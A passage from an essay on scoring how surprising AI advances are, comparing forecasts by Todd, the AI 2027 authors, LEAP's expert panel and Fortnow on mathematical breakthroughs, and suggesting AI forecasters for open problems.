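That miss of 62 percentage points is striking, but it can't be converted into bits of surprise because Todd gave a single number with no range. The surprise would be 1.7 bits if Todd had thought a score above 90 had a 30 per cent chance, and 6.6 bits if Todd had given it a 1 per cent chance. Todd's number was also an extrapolation, so the miss is closer to an ordinary jump measured against one person's reading of the trend.

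### Whose forecast?

How surprising an advance is depends on the forecasts as well as the technology. Todd found that most people had expected too little progress, but Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, reported that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65 per cent of the pace in their own scenario, *AI 2027*. They later raised the estimate to 75 per cent. Their period overlaps with Todd's, so roughly the same progress exceeded one set of forecasts and fell short of another.

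Someone who wants a particular answer can therefore choose a forecaster just as easily as a metric. LEAP's report quotes the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious on the Millennium problems, and DeepMind's chief executive, who said in January 2025 that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one, within "a year or year and a half". A different company solved Navier–Stokes 20 months after the January statement. The proof was a shock if judged by the first forecast and two months late if judged by the second. The safest choice is a large panel, named before the event, with the spread of its answers reported alongside the median. A quarter of LEAP's experts gave at least an even chance of success by 2030, while another quarter gave 10 per cent or less.

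The wording of a question can also make a result seem more surprising. Some of LEAP's forecasters gave low probabilities for 2027 and 2030 because the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize. They might have expected a proof by 2027 and still rated success as almost impossible. Part of the 3.3 bits in the table may therefore reflect the prize's rules.

Most statements about the future are too vague to score. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow wrote that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove assumptions such as a stronger version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis "in the near future". AI disproved that version ten years later. It is unclear whether ten years counts as the near future, and "unlikely" could mean 30 per cent or 1 per cent.

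Fortnow is now sceptical that AI will soon settle P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) advises anyone expecting this "don't hold your breath". A forecast that others could score might be "a 3 per cent chance that somebody publishes a computer-checked answer by the end of 2028". Under that forecast, the surprise if it happened would be 5.1 bits.

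AI may make such forecasts much easier to collect. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) says that prediction markets cover only a small sample of questions, and reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on traditional questions. A researcher could ask an AI forecaster for the probability that each of a thousand open problems will be solved by a given date, and store the answers before any of them is solved. But nobody yet knows how well AI forecasts less traditional questions, and the date of a proof that may need a new idea is probably among the hardest things to forecast.
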